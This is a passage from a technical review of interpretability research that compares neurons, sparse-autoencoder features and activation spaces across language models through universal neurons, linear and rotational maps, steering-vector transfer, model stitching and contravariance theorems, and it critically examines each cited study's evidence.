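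A second neuron, whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction, made predictions more certain. GPT2-small has a similar pair. But forcing a neuron to a fixed value doesn't prove that the model uses it to express uncertainty. In some cases, raising the first neuron's activation made the model more certain.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how a neuron affects an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens. A head divides a fixed total of attention among these tokens, and often gives nearly all of it to the marker at the beginning of the text. In the median head of GPT2-medium, the marker's contribution is about 19 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so attending to it effectively switches the head off. When the researchers deleted one neuron's contribution to the input of a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the marker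 and produced a larger output.

These experiments are good evidence of what the neurons do within one model, but weaker evidence for a one-to-one match, because Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether a neuron and its closest partner in a model trained from another seed have the same effect.

### When universal neurons appear in training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five small models through training. They computed the excess correlation separately for each pair of models, using 5 million tokens, and averaged the resulting shares:

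| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the growth happened before the first of these checkpoints, a quarter of the way through training, so we can't tell from this experiment exactly when it occurred. The share depends much more on the threshold than on later training. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the share, while tripling the number of training steps raises it by only about a fifth.

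Over 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, and over 90 percent in the last two layers. Neurons in the middle layers were less stable.

Nandan and colleagues then set the universal neurons' outputs to zero, which substantially changed the models' predictions and raised their loss. Removing the universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. Removing non-universal neurons had little effect, which the researchers took as evidence that universal neurons are central to the computation.

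The size of this contrast is hard to interpret. They describe the comparison group as all non-universal neurons, which would mean that a model barely changes when it loses about 94 percent of its MLP neurons. That would be remarkable, and they do not state whether they limited the group to the same number of neurons as the universal one. In addition, removing a neuron tests how important it is, not what it does. Two neurons in different models could both be important and still affect the output differently.

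### Shared features without partner neurons

Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does. Anthropic (2023) had made a similar argument on the grounds that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons could give each feature its own direction in activation space, with the directions overlapping slightly. Each feature would then be spread across many neurons, which it would share with many other features.

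If that is right, two models can share a feature without having matching neurons for it. This can happen even when there are no more features than neurons, because spreading each feature across many neurons is enough to hide a match. Suppose two models both represent the same 100 independent features, which vary by equal amounts. The first model has one neuron for each feature. In the second, every neuron adds up all 100 features with equal weights but a different pattern of plus and minus signs. With suitable patterns, a linear map recovers every feature exactly, but no neuron in one model has a correlation above 0.1 with any neuron in the other, because each feature accounts for only a hundredth of each mixed neuron's variance. The second model is a larger version of network C in the earlier example.

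The low share doesn't establish that the features are shared, either. Testing whether they are requires a comparison that can detect features spread across neurons, using linear maps or SAE dictionaries.

### Readable neurons in larger models

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata questions whether neurons are as tangled as superposition would suggest, and argues that researchers misread the classic examples, including one from *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

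These figures depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as a single function. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata regards such extensions as a concept growing rather than as an arbitrary mixture.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more detailed evidence from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in Qwen's expert layers raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token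 fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So a prediction may involve a great many neurons, even if each one is readable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote one of the Gospels. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect in both contexts. Another model might have a separate "John" neuron for each context, and activation correlations would then understate how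 much the two models have in common.

Neither Cammarata's estimate nor Shone and Dunlap's comes from pairing neurons across separately trained models. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers of the same model and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they compare each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base model. This pairing is known in advance because finetuning starts from the base model's weights, but there is no such known pairing between models trained from different seeds.

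Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons in GPT-2 models are usually readable, but this doesn't imply that readable neurons are usually universal. If most neurons in these models had one main job, superposition would be a poor explanation for why so few of them are universal. Two models could still have perfectly readable neurons that combine jobs differently. Suppose a neuron in one model has job p at its positive pole and job q at its negative pole, while a neuron in another has p and r. If the three jobs are independent and have equal variance, the neurons' correlation is only 0.5, although their positive poles match exactly.

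Models may also divide concepts more or less finely. Cammarata trained image classifiers across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small one might have a single neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. If the general neuron's activation were the sum of the activations of four specific neurons, which were independent and had equal variance, its correlation with each would be 0.5. A linear map could reproduce the general neuron exactly by adding the four, but a one-to-one match could use only one of them, leaving three-quarters of the general neuron's variance unexplained.

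## Linear maps that carry features from one language model to another

A linear map is the natural way to match two models' residual streams, because the architecture does not fix the streams' axes. Researchers fit a matrix that maps one model's activations to the other's, then test whether a feature or an intervention found in the first model still works in the second.

### Fitting the map

To fit a map from model A to model B on a shared text, a researcher fills the tables X and Y with one residual-stream vector per token, taken from a chosen layer of each model. Both models must split the text into the same tokens, or the rows won't line up. This is one reason most of this work stays within model families that share a tokenizer.

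Least squares gives the general affine map with the smallest total squared error. After subtracting the average rows x̄ and ȳ from X and Y, the solution is

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY,  b = ȳ − x̄W

and the prediction for a new activation x is xW + b. Such a map has a great many weights. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has a stream of 2,304 coordinates, and its larger relative Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so a map between them has more than 8 million.

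If the two streams are equally wide, the researcher can allow only rotations (including reflections). Finding the rotation R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖ is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it also has an exact solution:

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ,  R = UVᵀ

The first equation is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. It gives pairs of directions, one in each model, and Σ holds the strength with which each pair varies together. R rotates each of A's directions onto the paired direction in B. This R minimizes the error because a rotation doesn't change the lengths of X's rows, so the error depends only on how well XR aligns with Y. That alignment reaches its maximum, the sum of the strengths in Σ, when R matches every pair.

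Least squares and Procrustes can give different answers. In the earlier example, network A has units x1 and x2, and network B has units 2·x2 and x1. Least squares recovers B exactly. Procrustes swaps the units but cannot double one of them, so it explains only 80 percent of B's variance. A good fit with a rotation is stronger evidence of similarity than an equally good fit with a general map, because a rotation preserves every distance and angle.

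### Moving a dictionary or a steering vector

Suppose a researcher has trained an SAE on A and wants one for B. This takes two maps, one down from B to A (h ↦ hP↓ + b↓) and one up from A to B (h ↦ hP↑ + b↑). Mapping B's activation down, applying A's SAE and mapping the reconstruction back up is the same as applying a new SAE directly to B:

| Part | SAE for A | SAE for B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | Wₑ | P↓Wₑ |
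| Encoder constants | bₑ | b↓Wₑ + bₑ |
| Decoder directions | W_d | W_dP↑ |
| Decoder constant | b_d | b_dP↑ + b↑ |

Feature 50 of the old SAE becomes feature 50 of the new one, so the researcher doesn't have to search for matching features. But only a test on B can show whether the new feature 50 has the same meaning there.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers often compute one by taking the average activation on one set of texts, such as French ones, and subtracting the average on another, such as English ones. To move the vector to B, the researcher multiplies it by P↑ and leaves out the constant b↑, which would shift both averages equally and cancel out.

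### Between models of different sizes

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used this construction on pairs of models from the same family. They trained the upward and downward maps together, penalising each map's squared error and any failure of the two maps to undo each other. They then stitched the models together, running text through the early layers of one, mapping the result and finishing in the later layers of the other. The table shows each model's loss when predicting the next token, where lower is better:

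| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT2-small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original models' performance. The maps clearly carry a lot of information, since guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. But each of the six hybrids does worse than both of its source models. The hybrid that starts in Gemma-2-2B and finishes in Gemma-2-9B has a loss 0.92 higher than Gemma-2-9B alone, so its typical probability for the correct token is about 2.5 times smaller.

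Mapping the smaller model's activations into the larger model's activation space and back raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1 percent. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it may seem, because almost any larger space can hold a copy of a smaller one, whether or not the larger model uses the same features.

The transferred SAEs reconstructed the larger models' activations better than random SAEs but worse than SAEs trained on those models. This is partly because an SAE transferred from GPT2-small can read and write along at most 768 of the 1,024 independent directions in GPT2-medium's residual stream.

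A transferred SAE is still a good starting point for further training. On Pythia-160M, training from a transferred SAE took 30 to 50 percent less computation to reach about 90 percent explained variance than training from random weights, and the features' directions moved less during training. This estimate includes the computation needed to fit the maps, but it assumes that the smaller model's SAE already exists and that the researcher has stored the activations. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps takes more computation than it saves.

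### Which features transfer

Chen and colleagues also transferred probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, between models. On average across eight binary classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to activations mapped down from Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Successful transfer shows that the two models share the information needed for the task, though they may represent it differently.

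Steering is a more demanding test because the moved vector has to affect what the second model does. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make Gemma answer in another European language, moved them between the 2B and 9B models, and counted the answers in the intended language on 163 prompts that didn't ask for it. The moved vectors worked on average. They did about as well as vectors computed in the target model for some languages but almost nothing for others, and they tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

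To test which SAE features transfer, the researchers had another language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." They called a feature structural if it was active on every version and semantic if it was active on only some. A feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, and a feature for food would be semantic. For each feature, they multiplied its activation by its direct effect on the next token's score, and correlated this product before and after the transfer.

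Between the two GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features varied more, with many transferring very well and many very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while the part of the space that handles structure stays much the same. This would fit these results, but the method for separating structural from semantic features is rough, because it counts a semantic feature as structural if it happens to be active on all the rewrites. The measure of transfer is also only a correlation.

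A few features also kept their function. Gurnee and colleagues had found neurons that control how certain GPT-2's predictions are, and others that switch attention heads off. Chen and colleagues found SAE features in GPT2-small with similar properties. When transferred to GPT2-medium, two features associated with certainty still had large activations and still wrote mostly in directions with little direct effect on token scores. A feature that switched off an attention head in GPT2-small also switched one off in GPT2-medium, but it switched on another head there too, which the researchers could not explain. The same direction can therefore take part in different computations in the two models.

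### Steering a large model with a small one's vectors

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed a general reason for such results. They suppose that models trained on a given kind of data share one universal set of features, and that each model holds a compressed linear projection of it. A map from one model to another would undo the first projection and apply the second, and both steps are linear. The map is exact only if the first projection preserves everything that the second keeps. A smaller model will usually have lost some of this information, so the hypothesis predicts an approximate map at best.

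As evidence, Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map between the decoder directions of two SAEs, one from each Gemma model, with 16,384 features apiece. They considered the remaining error small, at a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of about 114. But if each direction has length 1, as is usual, the whole matrix they were predicting has a norm of only 128. A regression with 3,584 predictors would fit about 22 percent of the squared norm of pure noise of that size, leaving an error of about 113. The reported fit is therefore no better than chance. This is not surprising, because the test paired features by number, and separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily.

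Their steering experiments provide better evidence. They fitted an affine map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on 10 million tokens of the Pile and used it to transfer steering vectors. When steered with a transferred vector for mentioning dogs, the larger model continued a passage with a story about a dog-catcher instead of the new religion it had written about before steering. Their formula for transferring a vector adds the map's constant, which should cancel, so every transferred vector has the same extra component.

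The larger model was also steered on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, once with its own vectors and once with vectors moved from another model. How strongly it favoured one answer over the other was recorded for each question, and the two sets of results had average correlations between 0.73 and 0.98, depending on the task. These figures are hard to interpret because the same model answered the same questions both times, so the results would correlate strongly even if neither vector had any effect. A more informative test would compare the changes each vector causes, or include a random vector as a baseline.

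In another experiment, Bello and colleagues mapped the smaller model's SAE feature strengths, instead of its activations, to the larger model. This steered the larger model more effectively towards capital letters, dogs and French. They had predicted this because they considered the features universal and the activations a lossy summary of them. But an SAE also gives the map many more inputs, which could improve the fit even if the features aren't universal. Bello and colleagues note that another team, working at the same time, had mixed or negative results with affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear one.

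### Nine seeds and one rotation

A rotation can relate the residual streams of two copies of the same model, but not those of models of different sizes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds, each with a 512-dimensional residual stream. McCann also trained several copies of a transformer with about 104,000 parameters to track nested brackets.

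The main measure was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average activation, and negative for one that does worse. McCann trained an SAE on one Pythia copy and applied it directly to the others. Average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across the residual stream and was negative from the third layer's output onwards.

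McCann then used Procrustes to rotate each copy's activations to line up with those of the first and applied the same SAE again. Explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99, and in the bracket models it came within 0.025 of the SAE's score on its own model. The paper's abstract gives the 0.025 figure without restricting it to the bracket models, but the conclusion includes that restriction.

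The recovery shows that the copies' activations have similar overall shapes, but not necessarily that they contain the same features. McCann fed one of the bracket SAEs random noise with the same means and covariances as real activations. The SAE explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in this noise, which has no features beyond those statistics. That is close to the 0.976 to 0.990 for rotated activations. An SAE that reconstructs noise this well would reconstruct almost anything with the right covariance, and much of what Procrustes does is align covariances.

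A more specific test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. For the Pythia copies, the average correlation between a feature's activations in the two models was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, between 15 and 51 percent of features had a correlation above 0.5 after the rotation. On these figures, the rotation leaves a large residual, although McCann describes it as small. A correlation of 0.44 explains only about a fifth of a feature's variance.

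The copies may also differ in how they compute. In the bracket models, McCann aligned the copies' weights as closely as possible, then used one copy to predict how much removing each of ten components would raise another copy's loss. The predicted and actual effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, even though the copies' outputs were almost identical.

McCann makes the stronger claim that the fitted rotation R is indistinguishable from one drawn uniformly at random from all rotations. For Pythia, the distance ‖R − I‖ between R and the identity I (no rotation) averaged 31.99, and a random rotation would give about √(2 × 512) = 32. The eigenvalues of R, which describe the angles by which it turns the space, were also spread as they would be for a random rotation.

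Some randomness is expected, because random starting weights usually favour no direction, but these tests can't establish that the rotation is uniformly random. For example, a matrix that moves every coordinate along by one place, with the last going to the front, is not random, yet its distance from the identity matrix is exactly 32 and its eigenvalues are perfectly evenly spread. McCann checked that R is not close to any reordering of this kind, but other structure could pass the same tests. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a summary of the work, McCann asks for scrutiny of the claim that the rotation is random.

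The paper also reports that steering vectors from one Pythia copy have an "inverted" effect in the others unless they are rotated first. The experiment measured the size of the change in a model's predictions but not its direction, so it can't show that the effect reversed. The unrotated vectors changed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the predictions of the copy they came from. The abstract presents improvement after rotation as a result, but McCann lists it as a prediction still to be tested.

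### Why the decoder directions already matched

One of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia copy and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. Over 99 percent of features in the middle layers had a partner with a cosine above 0.5. The average cosine with the best partner was 0.91 to 0.93.

This could not happen if the copies had the same features in randomly rotated spaces. A random rotation of a 512-dimensional space makes a direction almost perpendicular to its original, with a cosine usually within 0.1 of zero. Each SAE had 4,096 features, so some directions would match better by chance, but even the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions would typically have a cosine below 0.2.

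McCann concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated spaces. But each decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations, so if the activations are rotated, its directions for the same features should rotate with them.

A simpler explanation is that the SAEs shared a starting point. If McCann initialised all of them with the same random directions and training moved these only slightly, the decoders would match regardless of what the models had learned. The numbers are plausible, because if each direction ended with a cosine of 0.96 to its starting point and two SAEs drifted independently, their directions would have a cosine of about 0.92 with each other. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that decoder directions can stay near their random starting values. Reconstruction stopped improving early in one training run, when the directions were still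 close to those values. SAEs also performed well when their directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

SAEs with different starting points agree less, even when trained on the same activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared two SAEs with about 32,000 features each and found one group of close matches and another of "orphans", whose assigned partners were mostly unrelated in meaning. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that the share of directions with a match in a retrained SAE fell from 91.8 percent with 512 features to 87.0 percent with 4,096 and 54.5 percent with 32,768. The data and matching rules differ from McCann's, but it would be surprising if SAEs trained on different models agreed more than SAEs trained on the same one.

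McCann does not state how the SAEs were initialised, so they may have shared a starting point. Retraining them from different random directions would show whether that produced the match. If the average cosine then fell below 0.2, the original match would have come from the initialisation. McCann's warning about relying on decoder cosines would still be sound, but for a different reason. Training a single dictionary jointly on several models avoids this comparison.

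### Different families and different depths

Chen, Bello and their colleagues worked within model families, and linear maps do worse between different families. In tests on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, a map fitted on general text carried a topic classifier between two Llama models with almost no loss of accuracy. Between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a similar map gave only about 71 percent accuracy on topics, where guessing would give 50 percent, and left a sentiment classifier near chance. Families differ in training data, architecture and tokenizers, so such a result doesn't show which difference is responsible.

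Models also differ in depth, so researchers must choose which layers to compare. For a given layer of the smaller model, Chen and colleagues chose the layer of the larger model whose activations correlated best with it. For example, they matched layer 20 of Gemma 2B to layer 33 of Gemma 9B, both about three-quarters of the way through. Bello and colleagues recommend comparing layers at similar relative depths, but they used layer 20 in both Gemma models. That is less than halfway through the larger model, so their maps may understate how well the two models match.

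Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, had a network learn the correspondence instead. For each prompt, their method, MATCHA, builds a table of weights for how much each layer of the source model contributes to predicting each layer of the target. It mixes the source layers using these weights, then applies one map, shared by all layers, to move the result into the target's space. They used only the activation at the last token of each prompt, so the two models didn't need to split the text into tokens the same way.

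MATCHA was trained on about 1,000 conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For pairs of similar size, it scored 0.83 for retrieving the right activation at the first attempt. The same method with layers paired by relative depth scored 0.73, and an earlier method that fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers scored 0.54. The advantage was much smaller on another of the four measures, where MATCHA scored 0.455 and the best alternative scored 0.449.

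The learned tables mostly preserved the order of the layers, but each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. Limiting each target layer to one source layer lowered every retrieval score. This suggests that models don't go through the same stages one layer at a time. Alternatively, averaging several source layers may help only by reducing noise, since each layer only adds to the residual stream and neighbouring layers therefore contain much the same information.

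Sudakov and colleagues found that MATCHA could transfer a steering intervention and a probe for detecting false answers between models better than the alternatives. But its mixing weights change with the input, and its shared map includes a small nonlinear network, so this result does not show that models from different families match linearly.

All these methods require pairs of activations from the same text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, which introduced vec2vec. It translates between the vectors that different models use to represent whole passages of text, without any examples of the same passage in both. Small nonlinear networks map each model's vectors into a shared space and out again. They are trained to match the distribution of real vectors, preserve the similarities between vectors, and recover the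 original vectors when translating back. This can work only if the cloud of vectors has a distinctive shape, because if it were perfectly round, every rotation would fit equally well. The translations had high cosine similarity to the true vectors, which is evidence that the models arrange texts in similar ways. The method also creates a security risk, since someone who steals only the vectors from a database may be able to learn about the documents behind them.

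### What a successful stitch proves

A stitched network can be accurate even when the two networks' features have little in common, as McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*. Stitching may therefore be less direct evidence of compatibility than it seems, even though the second network has to work with what it receives from the first.

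They studied image classifiers, in which a complicated function f turns an image x into a list of features, and a matrix C then turns the features into a score for each class. Network A computes C_A f_A(x), and network B computes C_B f_B(x). To stitch A's features to B's classifier, one needs a matrix M that maps the features of A into B's space. If B has at least as many features as there are classes, and no class's row of weights in C_B is a combination of the others, one can choose

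M = C_Bᵀ(C_BC_Bᵀ)⁻¹C_A

Multiplying by C_B gives C_BM = C_A, so the stitched network computes C_BMf_A(x) = C_Af_A(x). These are A's scores, so the stitched network has the same accuracy as A.

This argument does not use B's features f_B. The stitched network would perform just as well if B represented images in a completely different way, or if its feature layers were untrained. The map uses B's classifier only to reproduce A's answers.

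Stitching results can still be informative, because researchers usually choose the map differently. McNeely-White and colleagues themselves fitted maps between ten ImageNet classifiers by regression on 1.3 million images, using neither the labels nor the classifiers' weights. With these maps, the median accuracy was only 1.9 percent lower, in relative terms, than the source network's. They had criticised earlier stitching work for using labels to fit the map, since this in effect trains a new network.

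One of their controls shows how much the fitting method matters. When they used regression to map a trained network's features to those of an untrained network, the untrained network's classifier was right less than 0.1 percent of the time on the mapped features. With the same classifier, the formula above would have matched the trained network's accuracy, provided that the classifier's rows were linearly independent.

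Even with regression, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how well a map reproduces a network's features. ResNet-v2, one of the weaker classifiers, was right 78.7 percent of the time with its own features and about 82.5 percent with features mapped from a stronger network. A perfect reproduction of ResNet-v2's features would have left its accuracy unchanged, so the improvement shows that the map also carried extra information from the stronger network.

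McNeely-White and colleagues answered their own objection by also testing face recognition. A face-recognition system compares the features of two photographs directly, without a final classifier, so the shortcut through C_B is not available. Linear maps still largely preserved performance, even though some of the networks had trained on entirely different people.

The construction does not apply directly to language models either. A language model's final matrix has a row for each of tens of thousands of tokens but only a few hundred or thousand columns, so C_BM = C_A generally has no exact solution. Chen and colleagues also stitched in the middle of the models, where many nonlinear layers follow, and fitted their maps to activations instead of next-token loss. Their results are therefore better evidence of similarity than results from a stitch trained to give the right answers. The steering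 results are further evidence, because a map that only routes information to the output need not send a direction in one model to a direction with the same effect in the other.

Failure to stitch is not conclusive either, because it can depend on the training objective for the map as well as on the networks themselves. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* examined large vision models trained on different data and for different objectives. Fitting the map to match activations at the point of the stitch, or to do well on the final task, often reduced accuracy, especially when the stitch was in an early layer. Training the map to reproduce the second model's activations just before its output made the same kinds of models reliably stitchable. When the stitch came late in the network, the combined model could outperform both originals.

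## When a linear match forces a one-to-one match

A good linear map between two layers usually doesn't show whether their individual units correspond. But Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks match linearly at two successive layers, every unit that matters in the earlier layer must have its own counterpart in the other network. They call their work contravariance theory, after the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them can't differ as much.

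### Weak alignment, strong alignment and used units

The theory concerns networks whose layers compute weighted sums, z = Wh + b, of the previous layer's activations h and then apply a nonlinear function to each sum. It compares the sums themselves, before the nonlinearity. Networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if some affine map E(z) = Tz + a satisfies

z_B(x) = E(z_A(x)) for every input x in a stated set

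and sends different vectors to different vectors. B's layer must therefore be at least as wide as A's. The networks are strongly aligned if, in addition, each unit j of A has its own partner π(j) in B, such that

E(z)_π(j) = αⱼzⱼ

For ReLU, αⱼ can be any nonzero number. If it is negative, the two units have the same threshold but are active on opposite sides of it. For softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth approximation of ReLU, αⱼ must be 1.

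The theorem covers only units that have a nonlinear effect on the data, which are the units Yamins and Nayebi call "used". A ReLU unit is used if the inputs fall on both sides of its threshold, zⱼ = 0, and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight. If the inputs all fall on one side, the unit either stays off or passes its sum on unchanged, so changing the neighbouring weights could reproduce its effect. Units that share a threshold count as one.

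### Why a linear map cannot erase a kink

Suppose network A has weighted sums z1 and z2, while network B has the rotated versions (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2. These two layers match linearly. A's next layer computes sums of the form w1·ReLU(z1) + w2·ReLU(z2) + b. The graph of such a sum over the plane of z1 and z2 consists of flat pieces that meet at creases along the lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0. In B's next layer, the creases lie along z1 = −z2 and z1 = z2. A linear map can change the slopes of the flat pieces but cannot move the creases, so the networks no longer match linearly at the next layer.

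The general proof for ReLU runs this argument in reverse. It assumes that both layers match and shows that the creases, or kinks, must coincide:

1. Let Φ be the function that turns one layer's weighted sums into the next layer's. Because the networks match at both layers, mapping from A to B and then applying B's Φ gives the same result as applying A's Φ and then mapping: Φ_B(E₁(z)) = E₂(Φ_A(z)).
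2. Away from the thresholds, Φ_A is affine. At the threshold of unit j, its slope jumps by an amount proportional to the unit's outgoing weights, which are not all zero if the unit is used.
3. E₂ multiplies this jump by its matrix T₂. Because T₂ never sends a nonzero vector to zero, the kink survives. An affine map can't create new kinks either, so both sides of the equation have kinks in exactly the same places.
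4. Take a patch of unit j's threshold that no other unit of A shares. B has only finitely many units, so the threshold of at least one of them must coincide with part of this patch. It can't be more than one, because units that share a threshold count as one.
5. Two affine functions that are zero on the same plane are multiples of each other. B's unit is therefore αⱼ times A's.

A softplus unit has a bump of curvature instead of a kink, and the bump's position and width identify the unit. The proof uses a Fourier transform to separate overlapping bumps, starting with the narrowest. Because softplus is curved everywhere, a unit can count as used even if its input sum z never comes near zero. But at z = 10 the curvature is only about 1/5,500 of its peak, so the exact theorem can depend on effects too small to measure.

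### How many units must match

Let d be the number of units in A's layer, and let m be the smallest number of used units with which any network of the same general design can reach a given loss. If A reaches that loss, then

AxisAlign ≥ m/d

where AxisAlign is the share of A's units that have an exact partner. If the task forces a layer of 100 units to use at least 80, then at least 80 percent of them are matched. If A happens to use 95, all 95 are matched, but the bound provides a guarantee without anyone having to inspect A. In a layer of 1,000 units, the same task would guarantee only 8 percent.

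Yamins and Nayebi treat m as a measure of how hard the task is, so their conclusion that hard tasks produce matching units is partly true by definition: a hard task is one that forces a layer to use many units. Whether familiar tasks are hard in this sense is an empirical question. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks, because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the added units are useful. But if a network with half as many units in a layer can reach the same loss, m is at most half of d. Pruning a layer, or retraining the network with a narrower one, would therefore put an upper limit on the guarantee.

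Real networks never match exactly, so there is also an approximate version. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the root-mean-square errors of the linear maps at the two layers, and ‖W‖ the size of B's weights between them. The share of units matched to an accuracy of at least θ, where 1 is perfect, is then at least

m/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d)

The constant κ depends on θ and on the family of networks. If the combined error in brackets is 0.2 and κ is 0.1, at most 4 of the 80 required units can fail, which leaves 76 percent matched. If κ is 0.01, the upper limit on failures is 400, which is more than the 80 required units, so the formula no longer guarantees any matches.

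No one knows which case is realistic, since Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated κ for any standard architecture. They prove by contradiction that κ is greater than zero. If mismatched units persisted while the errors shrank to zero, some sequence of network pairs would approach a pair that matched linearly but not unit by unit, which the exact theorem rules out. The proof assumes the weights are bounded. It shows that sufficiently good linear maps force the required units to match, but not how good the maps must be.

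### The inputs decide which units count

Even a perfect linear match does not guarantee that a ReLU unit has a counterpart in the other network if none of the inputs activate it, and which units this affects depends on the inputs.

Networks A and D from the earlier example show the same dependence. Here x1 and x2 are A's weighted sums, and D has x1 in both units. On inputs where x1 = x2, the two networks match perfectly, but both of A's units cross their thresholds at the same point, so they count as one unit in the theorem. If the set also includes inputs where x1 and x2 differ, A has two used units, but D no longer matches it linearly and the theorem doesn't apply.

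The proof also assumes that the activations fill a continuous region, because a kink describes how a function changes between neighbouring points. A finite dataset can only approximate such a region. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a language model's activations are separate points however much text it processes.

### From the last layer to the first

The first theorem requires a linear match at two successive layers, but a second requires one only at the last layer compared. If every earlier layer is "minimal", the units match one-to-one all the way back to the earliest of these layers for almost all settings of the weights. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering.

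The proof works backwards one layer at a time. Write the next layer's weighted sums as a function of the original input:

Y(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼφ(gⱼ(x))

Here φ is the nonlinearity, gⱼ(x) is the weighted sum of unit j, and vⱼ is the vector of its outgoing weights. Once the next layer matches, both networks express the same function in this form. We then need to show that both expressions contain the same gⱼ. If they do, the current layer matches too, and the same argument applies to the layer before it.

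This is harder than the first proof because gⱼ already contains kinks from earlier layers. A ReLU layer is minimal if each unit adds a kink that no other unit in the layer shares, the next layer uses it, and no units are redundant. Different sets of units could still add up to the same function by coincidence, but Yamins and Nayebi prove that the weights that allow this have zero volume in the space of possible weights.

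Training does not pick weights evenly from the whole space, so these coincidences could matter even though they have zero volume. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour them, but leave the question open. Redundancy is a more concrete concern, because the duplicated and zero-output units that Theiss and colleagues used to change a network's similarity patterns would violate minimality, and many of GPT-2's universal neurons have near-duplicates within their own model.

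An error in the last layer's match can also grow on the way back. If e is that error and each step back multiplies it by at most L, the share of units matched to accuracy θ, k layers earlier, is at least

1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d)

Suppose e = 0.1, θ = 0.9 and d = 100. If L = 1, the guarantee is 99 percent at any depth. If L = 2, it is 36 percent after three steps, and there is no guarantee after four. These values are only illustrative, because L is another constant that no one has calculated.

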